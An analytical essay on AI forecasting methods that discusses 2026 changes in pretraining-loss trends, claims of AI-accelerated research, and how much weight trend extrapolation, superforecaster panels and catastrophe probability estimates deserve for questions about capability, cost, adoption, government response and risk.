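The 2027 scenario was also vaguer about the world than the 2021 one. Nardo finds this odd, because the newer team was larger, spent months on the scenario and looked only two years ahead, and attributes it to politics now mattering more. The team may equally have learned to express its uncertainty, which the 2021 scenario could not convey as a single story written over a weekend.

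### Trends that bend upward

All these methods depend on the trend staying put, and in 2026 one of the steadiest trends in AI changed.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing and code. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

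gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and the model that arrived around March 2026 brought two years of delayed research into use at once. On this reading the steep line is a company catching up. The average over the whole period would then be a better guide than either line, and it comes to a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate and a third of the new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits the catching-up story. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

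Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what determines a model's capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, largely because of reinforcement learning. In 2026 the reverse happened, when loss broke its trend but two broad capability indices, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use the extra text they generate while working on a problem.

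Evidence from Anthropic bears more directly on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff with deep access to the company found that its models' capabilities had improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as over the year before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for this speed-up. The METR staff attributed most of the continuing gain to AI doing research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

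Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Computing power grew no faster than before, so algorithms would have had to improve two to three times as fast. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, research speeds up only by the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra estimated roughly tenfold, because ideas get harder to find. If the speed-up then reinforces itself, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

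The blogger nostalgebraist disputes the feedback. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, he observes that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did about a year later. Each company's progress sped up once and was roughly steady before and after. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training method later. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* had also found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures and traced them to reasoning models.

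The two accounts match on the past year but differ on the next. A one-off improvement produces a new straight line, which forecasters can extend as they did the old one, while feedback produces a line that keeps getting steeper. Suppose the time horizon first doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. AI would reach month-long tasks after 18 months, instead of 23 if every doubling took four months. That difference is too small to detect in measurements as rough as METR's. But infinitely many doublings would fit within 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so the formula gives an infinite horizon at that point. Something has to slow the curve before then, and the formula doesn't show what or when.

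Cost could limit the growth of training computation. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020 the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. Four more years of that cost growth would make a training run about 150 times as expensive. Epoch AI thinks the trends could last until 2030. Cotra's model also projected that spending would level off, but the projected date has not arrived.

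A trend line fitted to the data up to 2025 would have underestimated progress in 2026, and one fitted only to the months since February relies on a handful of models from one company. Climate forecasters in the 1970s also had to choose where to start their trend lines, but they could justify their choice with physics. AI forecasters have a plausible mechanism but can't yet measure it well from outside the companies. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra wrote that her 14 January forecasts for 2026 already seemed "much too conservative" within two months.

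Companies may also change the loss curve on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each lab stop at agreed levels of loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve but listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit, since it leaves out reinforcement learning. A lab held to such a limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The loss curve could then flatten while the models kept improving, and anyone extending it would conclude that AI had slowed down.

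## Which kind of forecast deserves weight for which question about advanced AI?

Measured trends deserve the most weight for AI's abilities and costs over the next year or two. The best available guide to adoption and government response is the average judgement of forecasters whose past predictions have been scored, checked against a simple baseline. No method yet gives a single probability of catastrophe that a government could treat as accurate. Forecasters disagree about much of this, partly because they differ on what makes a number trustworthy.

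### What each camp trusts, and what it concedes

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project measure how fast AI is improving, build an explicit model around the trend and publish forecast dates. Anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see how far the date moves, as John Crox did with the biological anchors model. Kokotajlo accepts that he misjudged AI persuasion in 2021. His team also found that events had moved more slowly than in its *AI 2027* scenario, and it has since moved its dates both later and earlier.

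The Forecasting Research Institute recruits experts and superforecasters, rewards them for accuracy and combines their answers. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the people who made them, so for distant questions its 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The institute found that superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, and that accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of catastrophic risk.

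In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases or to a reliable theory. Car insurers have past cases. Asteroid researchers have both, since they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones and use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for human extinction caused by AI, so they consider any probability given for it a guess.

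They also doubt that reciprocal scoring solves the problem. They accept that it worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it works only if forecasters who try harder get closer to the truth, which may not happen when there is little evidence to study. The tournament's published medians also give future participants an obvious number to guess.

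But Narayanan and Kapoor think people can forecast AI milestones, and that a good record on earlier milestones is evidence of skill on later ones. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on extinction forecasts, but not to companies using those forecasts or, in principle, to giving unique events a probability.

### Capability

Questions about what AI will be able to do are most like the ones that cost forecasters answered by extending a trend. Researchers can measure test scores repeatedly, as they can solar prices, and recent forecasters would have done better by extending AI trends than by judging how hard the tasks seemed. The philosopher Dan Williams, who doubts that AI will transform the world within a few years, grants in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the record on capabilities seems to favour the people who expected fast progress.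 He thinks the best sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

The comparison with cost trends fails partly because no known law connects an AI system's inputs to its abilities. Physics lets climate modellers calculate the forcing, or warming influence, of a given rise in carbon dioxide, but nobody can calculate which jobs an AI model trained with ten times the computation could do.

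The AI trends are also short. METR's measurements of the software tasks that AI can complete go back only to 2019, while Farmer and Lafond's solar example used 34 years of prices. The table shows how much a forecast changes depending on whether it uses the long-run doubling time of seven months or the recent one of three and a half months.

| Years ahead | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 3.5 months | Ratio between the two forecasts |
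|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 11 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 17.1 | 380 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 34.3 | 145,000 |

A forecast that is uncertain by a factor of three can still help a company plan next year's products, but one that is uncertain by a factor of 145,000 shows little more than the direction of change. For comparison, the widest 95% range that Farmer and Lafond's method gave for solar prices 25 years ahead spanned a factor of a little over 200.

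Broad claims, such as that AI will match human professionals, are more like the old predictions of inventions, because someone has to decide what counts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought too weak a definition to mean much for policy. The expert panel defined AGI in a way much closer to what people care about, but its median date is decades away, so nobody can check it soon.

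### Cost

As with solar panels and batteries, manufacturers make computing hardware in growing numbers, and the price of a given amount of computation has fallen for decades. Cotra's 2020 assumptions about that price came close to what happened. A forecaster can reasonably extend the trend for ten years, using the error ranges from the technology studies.

The cost of getting a given result from an AI system also depends on algorithmic progress, where the record is short and past estimates are poor. Over ten years, the 30% a year that Cotra assumed reduces the computation needed for a fixed result about 14-fold, while the measured rate of about 200% a year reduces it about 59,000-fold. The two forecasts differ by a factor of over 4,000, even if hardware prices follow their trend exactly. Forecasters should state their hardware and algorithm forecasts separately, so that readers don't trust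 a guess about algorithms because the hardware forecast is good.

A forecaster who assumes that the price of AI will not fall below some level, as energy modellers wrongly did for solar panels, needs a reason, such as the cost of electricity. Electricity prices show no long decline to extrapolate, so the forecaster would do better to start from the current price.

### Adoption

How fast people and companies will adopt AI is a separate question. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, sets out two scenarios. In one, AI is a break in history, so comparisons with electricity, the internet or mobile phones are misleading because they suggest gradual change. In the other, which it credits to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI is a normal technology.

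The closest precedents for forecasts of AI adoption are earlier forecasts of energy demand and of how people would use new inventions. Both did badly, mostly by overstating change. But recent forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low, so a forecaster can't simply lower adoption estimates.

A high test score is weak evidence of wide use. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that both camps expect AI to ace most existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, unless strong AGI arrives first. Although they disagree about superintelligence, both therefore accept that a forecast of scores can't replace a forecast of use.

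Simple statistical models offer a baseline for the economic effects of advanced AI. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West tested six such models on long annual records of ten economic variables, using 136 series from up to 18 countries. For quantities that drift without returning to an average, they found that a random walk was reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but none of the models stayed well calibrated at 50 years. In its plainest form, a random walk takes today's value as the middle forecast, with a range that widens with the square root of the time ahead, so the 25-year range is about 1.6 times as wide as the 10-year range.

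Someone who expects AI to push economic growth far outside the range recorded with earlier technologies should have to explain why. But none of those technologies could do its own research, so that range can't show how likely such a break is. The range is most useful for questions about the next ten years or so in which AI spreads at roughly the pace of earlier technologies.

### Government response

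Expert forecasts of what governments will do about AI should be judged by the record of political forecasting, where experts did worse than simple rules on most questions. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Specialists may have a similar advantage in forecasting which countries will be able to train leading AI models, since they can count chips, power stations and engineers. Forecasting whether two rival governments will sign an AI treaty seems more like forecasting border changes.

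This comparison is a guess, because nobody has scored long-range forecasts of AI policy. By 1988 the nuclear specialists had more than 40 years of history to learn from, while forecasters of AI regulation have only a few. Nardo found that the political and cultural claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario mostly failed, which is a small piece of evidence.

Officials also need to know what a policy would achieve. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* distinguishes "state" forecasts, of what the world will look like, from "impact" forecasts, of the difference an action makes. Most research has tested state forecasts. For impact forecasts, *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results to compare. People overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still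 a fairly good predictor of the actual effect. An official could therefore use a panel of forecasters to rank policies, while expecting each policy to have a smaller effect than the panel predicts.

A forecast of what will happen if a policy passes doesn't necessarily tell us what the policy would cause. Alexander gives the example of a bad economy that helps the opposition win an election and then continues. A forecaster would be right to expect a weak economy if the opposition wins, but the win wouldn't be the cause. Likewise, governments are more likely to pass strict AI laws after serious accidents, so strict laws could be associated with more accidents even if they prevent some.

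One remedy is to ask forecasters about every combination of the other relevant factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing how well AI systems do this in *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real law. Success in the game won't prove that a method works on real governments, but the tests could reveal methods that fail even in a game.

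### Catastrophe

Estimates of the worst outcomes differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a concerned group gave 25% and a sceptical group gave 0.1%.

The closest precedents for forecasts about advanced AI are forecasts of nuclear war and biological attack, which also concern rare events and deliberate human choices, but there are few outcomes to score them against. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts of biological catastrophe and finds that the median superforecaster's estimate falls at about the 15th to 20th percentile of experts' estimates. It favors the superforecasters' estimates, partly because people with lower estimates were better at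 predicting what others would say, but it calls the evidence on long-range accuracy scant.

Narayanan and Kapoor likewise wrote that anyone who puts stock in extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' estimates. Since then, the experts' forecasts of AI progress have proved closer than the superforecasters', which weakens that advice for AI. Some of the superforecasters' low extinction estimates may rest on expecting progress to be too slow, since people who expect slow progress tend to give a low chance of disaster. But faster progress doesn't imply that AI will kill everyone, so the record doesn't show that the experts' 3% estimate is better.

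Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very rare risks. They compare two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates every risk smaller than that. This affects only one question in a hundred and worsens her average Brier score by about 0.0000003, so telling the two apart would take about a trillion questions.

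That number depends on the set-up, because the two forecasters answer different questions and nearly all of the events are fairly common. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, about 800 questions would give a 95% chance that the better forecaster scored better. Their objection still holds because nobody has 800 independent events that resemble extinction by AI, not because the scoring is flawed.

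Their policy conclusion is weaker. They say governments should reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions are likely to increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently claim that restrictions would raise it. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought governments should also check that those policies help if the risk is high.

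Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would replace the single probability with two numbers, which he calls Belief and Plausibility. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the Belief is one in six, and as many as four could have one, so the Plausibility is four in six. The gap between the two measures ignorance.

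An expert's 25% chance of extinction could likewise mean different things. It might rest on solid evidence, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%. Or the expert might have 0.1% worth of evidence for extinction, 0.3% against it and no idea about the other 99.6%, which also gives 25% because a quarter of the evidence points to extinction. Lohn wants policymakers to ask for the evidence on each side. The answers would still be judgements, but a minister could learn from them whether more research could settle the matter.

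### What happens when the steps are multiplied

Many forecasts of harm from AI combine several kinds of question. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that, by some date, AI can do most professional work, companies use it widely, and governments fail to prevent serious harm from it. Using invented numbers, suppose she gives capability a probability of 0.8 (range 0.6 to 0.9), wide use 0.5, and government failure 0.3 (range 0.05 to 0.7).

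| Case | Capability | Wide use | Government failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimates | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Capability low | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Capability high | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.135 |
| Government failure low | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Government failure high | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.28 |

The answer varies by a factor of 1.5 across the range for capability and by a factor of 14 across the range for government failure, so even a perfect forecast of capability would leave this forecaster almost as uncertain as before. Most scored forecasts about AI concern capability, so the best-tested part of such a calculation may have the least effect on the answer.

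Multiplying is correct only if each number is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The 0.5 must be the chance of wide use given that AI has the ability, and the 0.3 the chance of government failure given both ability and wide use. If three panels each answered one question without those conditions, multiplying their answers would treat the events as independent.

The three events probably aren't independent. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and fast progress makes all three events more likely. Their probabilities are 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5 with fast progress, and 0.65, 0.3 and 0.1 with slow progress. The averages are still 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, but the chance of all three events is about 0.18, compared with 0.12 if they were independent. If fast progress instead alarms governments into acting, so that the third probability, the chance of failure, is 0.1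 with fast progress and 0.5 with slow, the chance of all three falls to about 0.08.

Longer chains make this worse. *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on forecasting and the distant future, discusses a chain of five steps, each with an 80% chance. The whole chain has a 33% chance if the steps are independent and an 80% chance if they always succeed or fail together. The chain also covers only one route to harm. For example, an AI system could do damage inside the company that built it without being widely used.

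Estimates that vary widely are also hard to average. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that the ordinary average misleads when estimates span several orders of magnitude, because a few high estimates dominate it. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

In the invented example, if the low and high values for government failure were equally likely, the product would be either 0.02 or 0.28, and the probability of the event would be their ordinary average, 0.15. The geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, is about 0.075 because it gives less influence to the high value. Bates's way of presenting the result helps show that a high average may come from a minority of cases, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the ordinary average.

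### Does short-range skill carry over?

Most forecasters with good records earned them on questions about the next few months. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), the economists David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt consider how much such records tell us about longer-range forecasts. *When Decay Meets Stakes* reports that they find near-term forecasting can be informative but is fragile under domain shift, when conditions differ from those in which forecasters earned their records. AI is a severe case, because an AI that speeds up research would itself change those conditions.

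The essay proposes a simple rule for how skill might fade:

skill after h years = e^(−k × h)

The number k sets how fast skill fades. With k at 0.05, a forecaster keeps 61% of her skill at 10 years and 37% at 20. Nobody has shown that skill fades along this curve, and k probably varies by subject, since nuclear specialists kept their skill over 25 years much better than border forecasters did. The essay suggests measuring k for AI by scoring predictions made in 2010 against outcomes in 2020, and those made in 2015 against outcomes in 2025.

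Direct evidence is scarce. Tarsney notes in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* that no data set of truly long-range forecasts exists. In one experiment by Bernard, 511 people made 25,980 impact forecasts about seven randomised trials, each with results at least five years later. Experienced forecasters did better than academics, at least partly because they were better calibrated. But neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks, and advice on good forecasting didn't measurably help.

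Those results suggest that calibration carries over to new subjects, so a superforecaster's probabilities are less likely to be wildly overconfident. Knowing which outcomes are likely seems to depend more on knowledge of the subject. A sensible panel on AI would therefore include both superforecasters and specialists.

Forecasters could also test themselves on a series of earlier questions that lead up to a distant one. *When Decay Meets Stakes* proposes chains such as forecasting how many countries will adopt a safety standard by 2030 and then, if they do, how many laboratories will report incidents by 2035. Each question that resolves shows whether the forecasters understand the next link. The test takes years, and it can't cover a catastrophe that has no earlier steps to observe.

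### Widening the range and combining forecasts

Energy forecasters have built useful ranges from decades of their own errors. AI forecasters have too few past errors to do the same, but Farmer and Lafond's formula is a partial substitute. By that formula, a ten-year forecast based on seven past yearly changes has an expected error about 37% larger than one based on 33. The formula assumes that the underlying rate stays the same, and AI's rate has changed, so a forecaster should also run the calculation at both the slowest and fastest rates on record. The resulting range may be uncomfortably wide, as it was for METR's ten-year trend.

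When a forecast is very uncertain, a careful reader gives it less weight and stays closer to whatever he or she believed before seeing it. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* models this for predictions that grow less certain with time. In the simplest version:

weight on the forecast = V ÷ (V + E)

V is the expected squared error of the earlier belief, and E is that of the forecast. If V and E are equal, the forecast gets half the weight. If E is three times V at a longer horizon, the forecast gets a quarter. In practice, the hard part is choosing the earlier belief. Someone who starts from "no change" and someone who starts from "the trend continues" will still disagree after reading the same forecast.

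Combining forecasts helps most when their errors differ. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, acknowledges wide disagreement among respondents and recommends using the survey alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of forecasting experts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that averaging many people's answers can't remove a bias that most of them share. That is a good reason to combine different methods instead of adding more people of the same kind. Even then, the forecasts of panellists who follow METR's charts aren't fully independent of the trend in those charts.

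When combining forecasts, averaging the probabilities for a fixed date is better than averaging the dates. The median answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Suppose a trend model gives 80% by the same year. Equal weights produce 50%. Giving the model twice the weight raises that by ten points to 60%, while ignoring either source changes the equal-weight result by 30 points.
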